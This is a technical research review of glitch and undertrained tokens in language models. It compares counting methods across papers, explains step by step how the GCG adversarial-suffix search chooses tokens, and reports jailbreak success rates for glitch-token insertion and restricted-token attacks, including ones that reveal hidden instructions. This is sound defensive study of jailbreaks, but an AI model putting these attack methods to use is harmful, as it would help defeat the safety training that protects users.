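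GlitchHunter did badly in this comparison, with an average of 83 glitch tokens in 2,000. On Mistral-7B, it found 19, or about 1%. At least 302 of that model's roughly 32,000 tokens meet the definition, also about 1%, so picking tokens at random would have worked about as well. This result is hard to reconcile with the 100% precision that Li and colleagues report for an earlier version of the same model. Li and colleagues count tokens that fail only the spelling or length test as successes, while Wu and colleagues count them as false alarms, which probably explains much of the gap. Differences in how the two teams ran the tool may explain some of the rest.

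*One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), which also links glitch tokens to unsafe outputs, introduced a broader set of tests called GlitchQuiz. GlitchQuiz keeps the repetition, spelling and length tasks and adds more prompt variants. For *GlitchPatch*, Tang and colleagues ran one version of each task on every entry in ten vocabularies. They required exact repetition and classified a token as a glitch token if it failed any one task.

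### Why the counts differ

Mistral 7B appears in all four sets of results. The versions differ slightly, but not by nearly enough to explain the range.

| Source | What counts | Tokens | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and Bartolo | Probability below 1% in every repetition prompt (top 2% of candidates only) | 53 | 0.2% |
| Wu and colleagues | Wrong first choice in three repetition prompts (first 2,000 candidates only) | 302 | 0.9% |
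| Li and colleagues | Fails repetition, spelling or length | about 1,016 | 3.2% |
| Tang and colleagues | Fails repetition | 3,058 | 9.6% |
| Tang and colleagues | Fails repetition or spelling | 4,400 | 13.8% |
| Tang and colleagues | Fails repetition, spelling or length | 6,240 | 19.5% |

(The figure for Li and colleagues follows from their recall: GlitchHunter found about 600 tokens, which they give as 59% of the total.)

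The first two counts are minimums, because neither team tested the whole vocabulary. Both teams also left out any token that passed in at least one of several prompts. Tang and colleagues instead count a token if it fails any one task, so adding tasks can raise their count.

Even so, their repetition task alone flags about 58 times as many tokens as Land and Bartolo's test. This is partly because a model that gives the right token a probability of 5% passes Land and Bartolo's test but will usually fail the repetition task. Exact matching may also count some harmless slips as failures. Land and Bartolo note that models often repeat a token without its leading space, so they varied the quotation marks and spacing in their prompts.

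The length task has a large effect on the count. In Mistral-7B, 1,840 tokens fail only this task, which is 29% of the model's glitch tokens and about 35 times Land and Bartolo's count. Across the ten models, the share of glitch tokens that fail only the length task ranges from 15% to 29%. Qwen3.8-27B has the lowest overall glitch rate, at 11.86%. Its rate drops to 9.5% without the length task, and to 6.8% if only the repetition task is used.

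Tang and colleagues argue that failures on the length task must depend largely on the token, and not just on a general weakness at counting, because at least 80% of each vocabulary passes. But the tokens that fail could be the longer or more awkward ones. Results from the two sizes of Llama 3.1 in the study, which share a vocabulary, suggest this. Going from the 8B to the 70B model cuts the number of tokens that fail only the length task by 56%, from 5,447 to 2,390, while repetition failures fall by only 14%. Land and Bartolo's count falls by a similar 17% between the same two sizes of Llama 3. So most of the length failures seem to reflect how well a model counts characters, which improves with size.

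"Bitmap" is a glitch token under one definition but probably not an undertrained token under another. When Li and colleagues asked Llama-2-7B-chat for the word's length, the model answered 7. The word has six letters, so it fails one of their three tasks and goes on their list of glitch tokens. Land and Bartolo would count it as undertrained only if its probability stayed below 1% even after a prompt that repeated it many times. That is very unlikely for a common programming word, and the tokens they confirmed in Llama 2 are mostly long non-English words. "Mediabestanden" meets both definitions. It is on Land and Bartolo's list, and when Wu and colleagues asked Llama-2-7B-chat to repeat it, the model wrote "hello world".

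Li and colleagues' data also show that many glitch tokens in the broad sense aren't rare. They counted how often each model's glitch tokens occur in three large collections of instructions and chats. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, glitch tokens make up about 3% of the tokens in each collection and about 3% of the vocabulary, so on average they are about as common as other tokens, and some must be very common. Examples from other models include "wurden", an everyday German verb form that Llama-2-13B-chat repeated as "werden", and an offensive word that GPT-4 declined to repeat, though that refusal isn't evidence of how well the model knows the token.

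The broad definition can still be useful to someone running a product. Tang and colleagues tested five models on 2,000 glitch tokens each. For 71% of the tokens, the models failed at least one of three practical tasks: answering a question about a name, copying text exactly or completing an identifier in code. How much of this is specific to glitch tokens depends on how often the models fail the same tasks with normal tokens.

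The claim about adversarial suffixes is that the model has learned too little about certain tokens. Land and Bartolo's test comes closest to measuring this, and the OLMo counts support its results. A suffix full of tokens that fail the length task would not be evidence for the claim.

### Sightings in deployed models

When a model's weights are secret, researchers can't inspect its embeddings, so they have to guess which tokens to try. Land and Bartolo took candidates from open models with the same tokenizer, or chose long tokens that exist mainly as parts of even longer ones. They put the strings in a list of made-up passwords and asked the model to reformat the list without changing anything. Every OpenAI model they tested that predates GPT-4o got many of the strings wrong. GPT-4o's new tokenizer introduced new undertrained tokens, including one that seemed to make the model end its reply.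 Some of the strings they chose from Claude 2's tokenizer caused problems in Claude 2.1, but none did in Claude 3.

More recent models also have undertrained tokens. Willison (2025) relayed a search for them in DeepSeek-V3 and R1, which involved asking the models to repeat a string. The models sometimes took the token " Nameeee" for an emoji and sometimes for a mathematical expression. Finke asked the August 2025 version of GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", and it replied with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people". The meanings are close, so the model had probably learned something about the token even though it couldn't repeat it.

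Tang and colleagues made the most recent full counts, in ten models including Qwen3.8-27B and two Gemma 4 models. In one of their examples, a missing space matters, as it did with "TheNitrome". The model describes an icon library when asked about "fort awesome", but a game about building forts when asked about the glitch token "fortawesome".

Their evidence for newer closed models is weaker. For GPT-6 they cite a forum bug report of endless repetition, which can have other causes. For Claude Opus 5 they cite *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (Hruss, 2026), but the trigger in that case is a short phrase of ordinary words followed by a dash. The model continues the user's message as if it were unfinished, much as a base model would.

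Austin's Nerdy Things (2026), a blog, investigated a closely related failure in Opus 5 using over 1,300 calls to the model. Common Markdown punctuation, such as the mark for a heading or a horizontal rule, could trigger the failure when sent alone, but the HTML tag for a horizontal rule did not. Adding one line that told the model it was chatting with a user prevented the failure in all 24 trials. Heading marks and horizontal rules are very common in web text, so the failure is very unlikely to be caused by undertrained tokens. The model seems to have mistaken the message for the start of a document.

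## Does the search prefer rare tokens or pick them by chance?

A few undertrained tokens recur in attacks on Llama 2, and chance is a poor explanation for this. It could explain the general tendency to pick rare tokens, though, because even a search that ignored frequency would pick mostly rare ones. Whether GCG favors rare tokens more than chance would depends on how it picks each token.

### How GCG chooses a token

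GCG changes the suffix one token at a time to lower the loss. It uses a gradient to narrow the choice of swaps, because finding the best one by trying every token in every position would take 640,000 runs of the model for a suffix with 20 positions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

Let $e_a$ be the input embedding of the token $a$ now at some position, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to that embedding. The gradient is a vector that gives, for each value in the embedding, how fast the loss rises when that value increases. Replacing $a$ with another token $v$ changes the embedding by $e_v - e_a$, so the loss changes by approximately

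$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \approx (e_v - e_a)\cdot g$$

The more negative this score, the more promising the swap looks. The term $e_a \cdot g$ is the same for every candidate at a given position, so the ranking depends only on $e_v \cdot g$. One backward pass through the model, which computes the gradients, is enough to score the whole vocabulary at every position.

Each step of the search, as Zou and colleagues describe it, then has four parts:

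1. At every position in the suffix, list the 256 tokens with the most negative scores.
2. Make 512 trial suffixes. Each one changes a single randomly chosen position to a token drawn at random from that position's list.
3. Run the model on all 512 and compute the actual loss for each.
4. Keep the trial suffix with the lowest loss and start again.

In the main experiments, this ran for 500 steps on 20-token suffixes. The third part is necessary because the score is a linear estimate, which is accurate for small changes to an embedding, and swapping one token for another usually changes the embedding a lot.

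An older method, AutoPrompt, uses the same estimate but chooses one position before testing any tokens. GCG spreads its trials over all the positions, and this made a large difference. With Vicuna-7B, GCG made the model output the exact harmful string for 88% of the strings tested, compared with 25% for AutoPrompt. With Llama-2-7B-chat, the figures were 57% and 3%.

GCG does not use token frequency directly. It draws uniformly from its list of candidate tokens, so a rare token on the list is as likely to be tried as a common one. Rarity can therefore matter only if rare tokens are more likely to reach the list or more likely to be kept once tried.

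Some tokens also enter the suffix without lowering the loss. The published algorithm keeps the best of the 512 trials even when all of them are worse than the current suffix, so the loss can rise for a step. The token that raised it may stay if no later step replaces it.

### What chance alone predicts

Suppose the search had no preference at all and drew its tokens uniformly from the vocabulary. Under Zipf's law, the 1,000 most common tokens in a vocabulary of 32,000 make up this share of running text, where $r$ is a token's rank:

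$$\frac{\sum_{r=1}^{1000} 1/r}{\sum_{r=1}^{32000} 1/r} \approx \frac{7.49}{10.95} \approx 68\%$$

But they are only about 3% of the vocabulary. Twenty tokens of ordinary text contain about 14 of them on average, while twenty tokens drawn uniformly from the vocabulary contain about 0.6, and more than half of such random strings contain none. The rarest 16,000 tokens make up about 6% of ordinary text but half of a random string.

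So we should expect a large shift toward rare tokens by default. To show that the search prefers them, a study would have to find more rare tokens than a uniform draw gives.

The random baseline also has to be drawn only from tokens the search can choose. Zou and colleagues normally restrict the search to ASCII tokens, which contain only basic Latin letters, digits and common symbols, because other tokens more often change when the text is tokenized again. Geiping and colleagues count 25,420 such tokens for Llama 2. Many of the excluded tokens come from other scripts and are probably rare in Llama 2's mostly English training data. A baseline drawn from the full vocabulary would therefore contain a larger share of rare tokens than the set the search chooses from, which might hide a real preference for them.

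The entropies in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* are no higher than uniform drawing would predict. The published examples are 20 tokens long, so the story model's 2,043 prompts should contain about 41,000 tokens. The same number of uniform draws from its vocabulary would have an entropy of about 0.99, compared with 0.90 for the optimized prompts and 0.71 for the natural ones. The optimized prompts are about two thirds of the way from natural language to a uniform draw, so the search reuses some tokens more than chance would.

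Entropy is also the wrong measure for this question because it depends on how evenly a set of prompts uses its tokens, not on how rare those tokens are. Prompts that drew evenly on the 1,000 most common words would also score close to 1. The study's more direct evidence is a graph of how often the tokens in natural and optimized prompts occur in the training data, with one curve for each type of prompt. The graph lacks a third curve for tokens drawn uniformly from the set the search could use. If that curve matched the one for optimized prompts, chance would account for the whole difference in rarity.

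An even better test would record every list of 256 tokens and every swap the search keeps. Comparing the lists with the permitted vocabulary would show whether the gradient favors rare tokens. Comparing the kept tokens with all the tokens tried would show whether rare tokens lower the loss more often.

Chance poorly explains why particular tokens recur. If 20 of 32,000 tokens are undertrained, a uniform draw would put one in about one of every eighty 20-token strings. Any single ASCII token would appear in fewer than one in a thousand strings. Yet Geiping and colleagues found the same few glitch tokens so often that they stood out in a count over all their attacks. Many of the runs shared a model and a goal, so they were not independent, but that alone could hardly produce such a large gap.

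Brackets and pieces of chat formatting also rank near the top of the same count, and these are probably common in training data. So the search selects certain tokens much more often than chance would, but rarity isn't what they have in common.

### Why the length of an embedding could matter

If undertrained tokens do give the search a stronger signal, as *Demystifying optimized prompts* suggests, the lengths of their embeddings may be the reason. The part of the score that decides the ranking can be written as

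$$e_v \cdot g = \|e_v\|\,\|g\|\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the embedding and the gradient. For a given angle, a longer embedding gets a more extreme score, whether good or bad.

For a two-dimensional example, suppose the gradient is $g = (-1, 0)$, so that moving an embedding to the right lowers the loss, and the current token's embedding is $e_a = (0.1, 0.3)$.

| Candidate embedding | Length | $e_v - e_a$ | Score |
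|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | (0.2, 0.1) | −0.2 |
| (0.9, 1.2) | 1.5 | (0.8, 0.9) | −0.8 |
| (0.01, 0.01) | 0.014 | (−0.09, −0.29) | +0.09 |

The first two candidate vectors point in exactly the same direction, but the second is three times as long and scores four times as well. The third is almost zero, so choosing it is much like deleting the current token while keeping its position filled. Here the current token was helping slightly, so removing it would make the estimated loss a little worse.

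Small differences in embedding length could have a large effect on the list of 256. If embeddings point in random directions and nearly all have the same length, the scores follow a bell curve around zero, and a typical token has a 0.8% chance of making the list at any given position. The chance would be about 2.2% for a token whose embedding is 20% longer than usual and about 5.4% for one whose embedding is 50% longer. A token whose embedding is half the usual length would make the list less than once in a million tries.

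These figures come from the formula, not from measurements of any model. Real embeddings don't point in random directions. For example, if they all share a large component that happens to lower their gradient scores, a near-zero embedding can score better than almost all the others.

The actual loss probably depends on length much less than the estimate does. Most language models rescale each vector before the first layer processes it. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) reports that in GPT-2, LayerNorm, the usual form of this rescaling, evens out the lengths of the token embeddings when applied to them directly. After rescaling, the first two candidates in the example would give the first layer nearly the same input. The model also carries an unscaled copy forward, so length still has some effect. Rescaling would stretch a short embedding to the normal length,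 unless it is extremely short, so the embedding wouldn't work like a deletion.

GCG ranks tokens using the original embedding lengths, and the exact test then removes candidates that rank well only because their embeddings are long. A length effect should therefore be stronger in the candidate lists than in the finished suffixes. It should also be weaker when the search covers several models at once, because Zou and colleagues then scale the models' gradients to the same size and add them up, so a token needs a good combined score. A long embedding in one model helps less if the other models have a short one for the same token.

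### What real embeddings look like

The length argument favors rare tokens only if their embeddings are longer. GCG works with input embeddings, so the relevant lengths are those in the input table, or in the shared table if a model uses one for both input and output. Llama 2, Vicuna and Pythia have separate input and output tables.

*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research for the general rule that rare tokens have longer embeddings than frequent ones. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization* supports the rule for GPT-2, which uses the same table for input and output embeddings. Rarer tokens have embeddings whose values vary more (the rank correlation between this variation and the token's count is −0.63), and more variation makes an embedding longer if its values average about zero.

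The relationship between embedding length and token frequency was less simple in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026), which compared two versions of OLMo-1B, one with a shared input and output table and one with separate tables. After 10,000 training steps, or about 20 billion tokens, embedding length in the shared table and the separate output table rose with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences and then fell. Rare tokens in those two tables had shorter embeddings than mid-frequency tokens, and longer ones than only the most common tokens, if any. In the separate input table, nearly all the lengths were still between 0.8 and 1.0, close to where they started.

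This was early in training, and the pattern may change later. But Llama 2, Vicuna and Pythia-1.4B also have a separate input table, which GCG works with, and Pythia-1.4B is one of the two models for which anyone has compared optimized prompts with corpus counts. The best evidence that rare tokens have longer embeddings comes from a model with a shared table, so it may not apply to these three.

The difference between the tables comes from how they are trained. Lopardo and colleagues found that about 70% of the gradient reaching OLMo-1B's shared table over the first 1,000 steps came from the output side. After they aligned the tables mathematically, the finished shared table was also more similar to the separate output table (0.72 on average) than to the separate input table (0.53). In a model with a shared table, learning to predict tokens therefore mostly shapes the vectors that GCG ranks,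 and the vectors for rare tokens get this training even when those tokens never appear in the text.

A separate input table gets no such help. *TIDE* (2026) compares a token that occurs once in the training data with one that occurs about a million times. It estimates that the sum of squared gradients for the rare token's embedding is at most 1/100,000 of the common token's. Its assumptions seem to support only a looser limit of about 1/700, because the common token appears in all of the roughly 7,300 batches of 16,384 tokens, the rare token appears in one, and the calculation allows for a tenfold difference in the size of their gradients. Under either limit, the rare token's input embedding stays nearly untrained.

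Bernas and colleagues' measurements seem to contradict this, but they leave out the start of training, when frequent tokens do much of their moving. In the part they measured, the input embeddings of rarer tokens strayed further from their average positions in the Pythia and SmolLM2 models (the correlation with log-frequency was about −0.5). A rare token's few updates are spread over the whole run, so it may still be moving late in training. The correlation was much weaker in EuroBERT, a multilingual model trained to fill in hidden words, at −0.2 in one size and 0.1 in another.

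Completely unused tokens are a different case. In models with separate input and output embedding tables, weight decay tends to leave these tokens with short input embeddings. Land and Bartolo found most of their candidates by looking for such embeddings. Their candidates for Llama 2 included "Mediabestanden" and "oreferrer", so both should be among the shortest 2% of its input embeddings. If length decided which tokens GCG tries, it would rarely try these two. Yet they recur in the attack strings, so the length argument fails for the tokens that drew attention to the subject. Their gradient scores during a search would show how they get selected, but the frequency counts don't include those scores.

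At least one toolkit, described in vauban's *Tokenizer Embedding Analysis*, has a GCG search with an option to exclude glitch tokens because they make the model produce noise and so waste steps. This conflicts with the idea that such tokens are especially useful to an attacker, though the page gives no comparison of searches with and without them. GCG's exact test should also reject most of these tokens, since a model that produces noise is unlikely to begin with the agreeable opening.

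The option excludes tokens whose embedding lengths are more than three standard deviations from the average. The project's own data give little support for this method. In two small Qwen2.5 models, 0.3% of the 2,000 tokens with the shortest embeddings behaved abnormally, compared with 0.3% and 0.6% of randomly selected tokens. These figures show no enrichment for abnormal tokens among short embeddings, although vauban describes them as enriched. Both models use a shared embedding table, where shortness is a weaker sign that a token went unused.

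### Tokens inside the cloud

The position of a token's embedding among the others may matter more than its length. The convex hull of the embeddings is the region inside a surface stretched tightly around the outermost points. An embedding in the interior is a weighted average of points on the surface, so its dot product with any vector is the same weighted average of theirs and can't exceed the highest of them. *Stolen Probability* (2020) proved that a token whose output embedding is inside the hull therefore can't be the model's most probable next token in any context.

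Many of the original glitch tokens may be in this position. The LessWrong post *Explaining SolidGoldMagikarp by looking at it from random۪* took the 50,257 token embeddings of GPT-J, drew 3 million random directions, and recorded which token lay furthest along each one. A token inside the hull would never be furthest. 510 tokens never were, including 85 of the 133 that Rumbelow and Watkins had called "truly weird". When random vectors replaced the embeddings, every vector was furthest at least 16 times.

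This doesn't prove that the 85 are inside. The embeddings have 4,096 dimensions, and 3 million tries could easily miss a point on the surface that sticks out only slightly. The first 93 tokens in the vocabulary are ordinary letters, digits and punctuation marks, and 72 of them also never came first. 48 of the "truly weird" tokens did come first at least once, so they can't be inside.

*A mechanistic explanation for SolidGoldMagikarp-like tokens* reports a similar result for GPT-2, where some glitch tokens' output embeddings don't lie furthest along any direction. Its author has said that corrections are pending. GPT-2 uses the same table for input and output embeddings, so the result would apply to its input embeddings too. It is less clear which embeddings the GPT-J result applies to, because GPT-J has two tables and the random-direction post uses the prediction formula from the original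 GPT paper, which assumes a shared table.

If the result does hold for input embeddings, it applies directly to GCG, whose top candidate is the token furthest along the direction opposite the gradient. Finding that token is the same operation as finding the token furthest along a random direction, so a token inside the hull can never have the best score at any position. It can still be among the best 256, so GCG may try it and even keep it, but the geometry makes this less likely, which would bias the search against glitch tokens.

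The experiment also suggests how a search could favor certain tokens regardless of its goal. On average, each token should have come first about 60 times, but the most frequent one did so 1,760 times. The top ten were seemingly random characters, accented capital vowels, and the words "gif" and "kids". Tokens that rank first in so many directions would get onto GCG's lists under many different gradients. But real gradients aren't random directions, and nobody has checked whether these tokens recur in attacks on GPT-J.

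The vauban page also credits the figure of 85 out of 133 to Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), but *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* instead tests whether the embeddings around each token form a smooth surface. For each token, it counts the other tokens within a given distance and looks for abrupt changes in how fast that count grows with distance, which would mean the surface isn't smooth. In the input embeddings of four models, between 33 and 68 tokens per model failed the main test. Most were beginnings of words or meaningless fragments. Robinson and colleagues didn't compare the failures with token frequency, and the tokens that failed in Llemma-7B and Mistral-7B were quite different even though the two models share a vocabulary.

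Glitch tokens also tend to have similar embeddings. Li and colleagues plotted the embeddings of Llama-2-7B-chat in two dimensions and found that its glitch tokens formed clusters. Tokens with nearly identical embeddings get nearly identical scores, so they should enter GCG's lists in groups. In Gemma 2B, which has a shared table and more than 3,000 confirmed undertrained tokens, a single favorable gradient could in principle fill all 256 places in one position's list with them, while the lists for most other positions would contain none. An average over a few searches could then make the preference look much stronger or weaker than it is.

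Tokens that are rare but still used may be more isolated in embedding space. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) replaced tokens with their nearest neighbors and found that the embedding moved further when the token was rare. Vector length could explain part of this, since a long vector moves further than a short one when both turn by the same angle. A larger jump also makes GCG's estimate of a swap's effect less reliable, so a rare token's actual effect on the loss may be harder to predict and more often very good or very bad. Since GCG keeps only the best of 512 trials and discards the rest, rare tokens could have an advantage even if they were no better on average. This is speculative, but a record of winning swaps would reveal such an effect.

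### Attacks built from restricted sets of tokens

Forbidding certain tokens tests more directly whether an attack needs them. Geiping and colleagues ran GCG on Llama-2-7B-chat with several restricted token sets. The table gives the success rates of individual strings they published, so it shows what is possible with each set, not how well the set does on average. Success is the share of the target text that appears in the model's output, averaged over 50 replies.

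| Permitted tokens | Number of tokens | Reveal hidden instructions | Promise a refund | End the conversation | Output fixed numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCII | 25,420 | 69%, 73% | 91–100% | 100% | 100% |
| Non-Latin | 6,090 | 82% | – | 100% | 100% |
| Non-alphabetic | 1,582 | 80% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Chinese | 700 | 63% | – | – | – |
| Single characters | 94 | – | – | 73%, 100% | 31% |

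Geiping and colleagues also compared the token sets more systematically for attacks that reveal hidden instructions. Attacks made from non-alphabetic or non-Latin tokens succeeded slightly more often than those using the full ASCII set, while attacks restricted to English words succeeded less often.

The non-alphabetic set is the most informative about glitch tokens. All five glitch tokens that Geiping and colleagues listed for Llama 2 are made of letters, as are most of the undertrained tokens that Land and Bartolo confirmed in the model. Restricting the attacks to non-alphabetic tokens excludes these tokens, and the attacks still work for three of the four goals in the table. Geiping and colleagues also show a jailbreak made only of non-alphabetic tokens, but give no success rate for it. The non-Latin set is less useful because it may include tokens that Llama 2 rarely saw in training.

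Limiting the search to the 94 single characters comes closest to removing rare tokens. These are the letters, digits and symbols on an ordinary keyboard, and it is very unlikely that Llama 2 learned little about any of them. Strings built from them could still end a conversation every time, but they succeeded only 31% of the time on the fixed numbers. A smaller set also gives the search fewer combinations to try, so the lower rate doesn't show that the search needed rare tokens.

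These small sets also weaken any bias from the gradient. At each position, Geiping and colleagues list the best 256 tokens, or half the permitted set if that is smaller. The list includes about 1% of the ASCII set, 16% of the non-alphabetic tokens and half of the single characters. With the two smaller sets, the length of an embedding can therefore make much less difference to which tokens are tried.

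Punctuation probably fails on refunds because it doesn't carry the needed meaning. The successful ASCII strings contain fragments of the chatbot's sentence, which punctuation can't supply. A string made only of word tokens reached 100%. Success seems to depend on having tokens that suit the search's goal, and for some goals brackets and quotation marks are enough.

The researchers also removed code-related tokens from the ASCII set, including all brackets, dots, and keywords such as "insert". This removed only 1,399 of the 25,420 tokens, but it made attacks for revealing hidden instructions less successful. They didn't run a similar experiment for rare tokens. It would compare the success rates of two searches, one without the least frequent ASCII tokens and one without an equal number of random tokens.

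## Does an undertrained token alone make a model comply with a harmful request?

Adding one glitch token to a harmful request sometimes stops a model from refusing it. How often this happens is less clear, because 96% of requests led to unsafe outputs in one of the two main tests and 23% did in the other, where few of the tokens were severely undertrained. Even when a model doesn't refuse, its output may be useless to an attacker.

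### Two tests with very different rates

In *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, Tang and colleagues report an average unsafe rate of 96.36% across the models they tested. The rate fell to 2.87% after they applied GlitchEdit, which edits the embeddings of glitch tokens. They disclosed the problem to nine AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

Tang and colleagues, mostly the same team, ran a similar test for *GlitchPatch* on Mistral-7B, Qwen3.8-27B and Llama-3.1-70B. They gave each model 1,000 harmful requests and inserted a glitch token into each one, drawn uniformly from those that had failed at least one of their three detection tasks. On average, GPT-5.6-Terra judged 23.4% of the outputs unsafe. It agreed with two human annotators on 93% of a random sample of 100 outputs.

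*GlitchPatch* follows the earlier paper's protocol and presents this rate as reproducing that paper's findings, but does not explain why the rate is only a quarter as high.

The choice of tokens could explain why the earlier study's rate of unsafe outputs was higher than the later study's before repair with GlitchEdit but lower afterward (2.87% versus 8.8%). If the earlier study selected tokens that were especially disruptive and that GlitchEdit could repair, its rate would start higher and end lower than with a random sample. Weaker models or a stricter judge would probably have raised the earlier study's rates both before and after repair.

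Repeated attempts are another possibility. If a single random token works 23.4% of the time and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 12 tokens works is

$$1 - (1 - 0.234)^{12} \approx 0.96$$

A study that tried a dozen tokens on each request and counted the request as broken if any of them worked could therefore report about 96% for the same models. That figure assumes the attempts are independent, but some requests are easier to get answered than others, so reaching 96% would probably take more than 12 tokens.

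Tang and colleagues also report that the effect transfers between model families, tokenizers, commercial systems and moderation systems. Undertrained embeddings don't easily explain this transfer, or that of GCG suffixes, because another tokenizer may split the string into several tokens. But some strings may be undertrained tokens in several vocabularies, because tokenizers learn from similar web data. A moderation system missing harmful text is also a different failure from a model answering a harmful request.

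### The same text with different tokens

The strongest evidence that the tokens themselves matter comes from repeating the *GlitchPatch* test after replacing the glitch token with normal tokens that spell exactly the same text. Unsafe outputs fell from 23.4% to 6.1%. The model's weights were unchanged, and it always picked the most probable next token, so its outputs did not vary by chance.

This is close to a controlled experiment. Both versions contain the same request and an odd string, so neither of these can explain the fall in refusals. The researchers chose replacement sequences that the model could repeat, spell and count correctly, without selecting for their effect on refusals, and the refusals seem to have come back as a side effect.

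The fall is also too large to be sampling error. Mistral-7B produced 309 unsafe outputs out of 1,000 before the repair and 92 after it. The judge's errors are a greater concern. Its labels differed from the annotators' on 7% of the outputs they checked, which is more than the 6.1% unsafe rate that remained after repair. The rate after repair is therefore imprecise, but errors of this size couldn't produce a 17-point difference unless they were much more common in one condition than in the other.

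The test has no results for the same requests without any glitch token. *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* shows how much this baseline can matter. Falcon-7B gave harmful outputs for 73% of requests without any added space and 84% when the researchers added a single space to the end of its input, so the 84% figure alone would make the space's effect look much larger than it was.

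The repaired requests can partly stand in for the missing baseline. For Qwen3.8-27B, the method has replacements for 89.2% of the glitch tokens. The other 10.8% go into the model unchanged, so their outputs stay the same. If those tokens are about as harmful as the rest, they account for about 2.4 percentage points of the 4.9% unsafe rate after repair. The unsafe rate is then about 3% for requests in which the same string was encoded as normal tokens, compared with 22.1% before the repair. The rate for the plain requests is probably similarly low, unless an odd string in a request makes the model more cautious.

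Splitting the token could also affect the output by itself, because the repaired request is up to eight tokens longer and divides the text in a way the tokenizer normally wouldn't. The researchers could have checked for this by inserting normal tokens into the same requests and splitting those too. If unsafe outputs also fell in that case, the glitch tokens would not explain the drop.

Tang and colleagues ran the same test with three other repairs. GlitchProber corrects the model's activations, GlitchCleaner adds a small trained component to the model, and GlitchEdit changes the token's embedding. The last column gives the average share of all glitch tokens that each method fixed in these three models, as measured by the repetition, spelling and length tasks.

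| Repair | Mistral-7B unsafe | Qwen3.8-27B unsafe | Llama-3.1-70B unsafe | Average unsafe | Glitch tokens fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9% | 22.1% | 17.3% | 23.4% | – |
| GlitchProber | 28.3% | 19.6% | 15.8% | 21.2% | 26% |
| GlitchCleaner | 21.4% | 14.1% | 11.2% | 15.6% | 73% |
| GlitchEdit | 12.7% | 7.6% | 6.2% | 8.8% | 60% |
| GlitchPatch | 9.2% | 4.9% | 4.1% | 6.1% | 87% |

Misreading the token does not seem to be the whole cause of unsafe outputs, because fixing more tokens does not always remove more of those outputs. GlitchEdit and GlitchPatch remove 62% and 74% of the unsafe outputs, fairly close to the share of tokens each one fixes. But GlitchCleaner fixes more tokens than GlitchEdit and removes only a third of the unsafe outputs. A model can apparently learn to repeat and spell a token correctly while the token still interferes with refusal.

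GlitchEdit and GlitchPatch both change the vectors that enter the model's first layer. The other two methods keep the original embedding and correct its effects later. This suggests that the embedding itself causes part of the problem, although four methods are too few to establish that. Tang and colleagues also describe GlitchEdit as targeting unsafe behavior directly, which could explain its advantage over GlitchCleaner.

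### How many of these tokens were undertrained

The *GlitchPatch* test used a broad definition of glitch tokens, so it provides much weaker evidence about severely undertrained ones. That definition covers 6,240 tokens in Mistral-7B, while Land and Bartolo confirmed 53 as undertrained. A uniform sample of 1,000 from the larger set would contain about eight of the 53. Even if all eight led to unsafe outputs, they would account for only a small part of the 309 unsafe outputs that the judge found.

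Even if we use Wu and colleagues' looser count of 302 tokens, only about 48 would be in the sample, which is still far fewer than 309.

Most of the unsafe outputs must therefore have come from requests with tokens that the model handles at least partly. Some of these tokens are probably ordinary words whose letters the model miscounts. It is hard to see why such a word would weaken a refusal, or why splitting it would restore one. *GlitchPatch* does not break down unsafe rates by type of failure. If the unsafe outputs were concentrated among tokens the model fails to repeat, this would support poor training as the explanation. An even spread across failure types would suggest that something else about the insertion or the splitting matters.

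### Failing to refuse and giving usable help

A model can fail to refuse a harmful request without helping with it. "Compliance" should mean giving accurate instructions, which is what an attacker wants. A model that doesn't refuse may instead write something harmless, misunderstand the request or produce nonsense. Complete loss of coherent output is usually called collapse.

The developers of vauban, the toolkit that can exclude glitch tokens from a GCG search, ran a small test on two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. They identified 22 anomalous tokens in the models and placed them in front of harmful requests. The models failed to refuse with 20 of the tokens, but none of the tokens made them comply. All 22 made them write a meaningless mixture of words from many languages.

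The collapse was severe. The entropy of the models' predictions rose to between 9.0 and 9.8, from a normal value of about 1.9 in the smaller model. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is common in machine learning, the models were about as uncertain as if they were choosing among 8,000 to 18,000 equally likely tokens, compared with about seven normally for the smaller model.

Vauban's developers conclude that the tokens stop the models from understanding the input at all, rather than getting around their safety training. This is probably right for these 22 tokens. But the test flags a token only when the model's entropy is extremely high in three different prompts, so it selects tokens that cause collapse. It would miss a token if the model confidently mistook it for another word and answered coherently. The models are also tiny by current standards, and larger ones may be harder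 to disrupt.

Collapse is unlikely to explain most of the *GlitchPatch* results. In a separate experiment with the same three models, Tang and colleagues put glitch tokens into ordinary sentences and asked questions that depended only on the words around them. The models answered 89.4% of these questions correctly before *GlitchPatch*'s repair and 89.3% after it. The glitch tokens rarely kept the models from understanding the rest of the sentence, so they could presumably read most of the harmful requests as well.

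The 23.4% is best read as the share of requests for which the model began to produce something unsafe, not necessarily the share that got useful answers. The models could write at most 64 tokens per response, or about 50 English words. That is enough for the judge to see that a model has agreed and started on an answer, but usually too little to see whether complete instructions would follow.

### How a judge can confuse them

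The simplest judges search the output for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and count the attack as successful if they find none. Under this rule, the 22 tokens in the Qwen2.5 test would have an attack success rate of 91%, even though none produced usable help. A study that used such a judge with highly disruptive tokens could get a rate similar to the 96.36% in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, and a repair that restored normal refusals would then bring the rate close to zero. This is only one possible explanation for the 96.36% figure.

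*Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* compares phrase matching with manual checks of 80 outputs and finds that the two agree on 74. The six disagreements included refusals in other languages, gibberish, code and safe answers. For example, ChatGLM-6B responded to a request for a guide to identity theft with a warning that it is a serious crime and advice to protect personal information. Phrase matching counted this attack as a success because the reply contains no phrase on the list.

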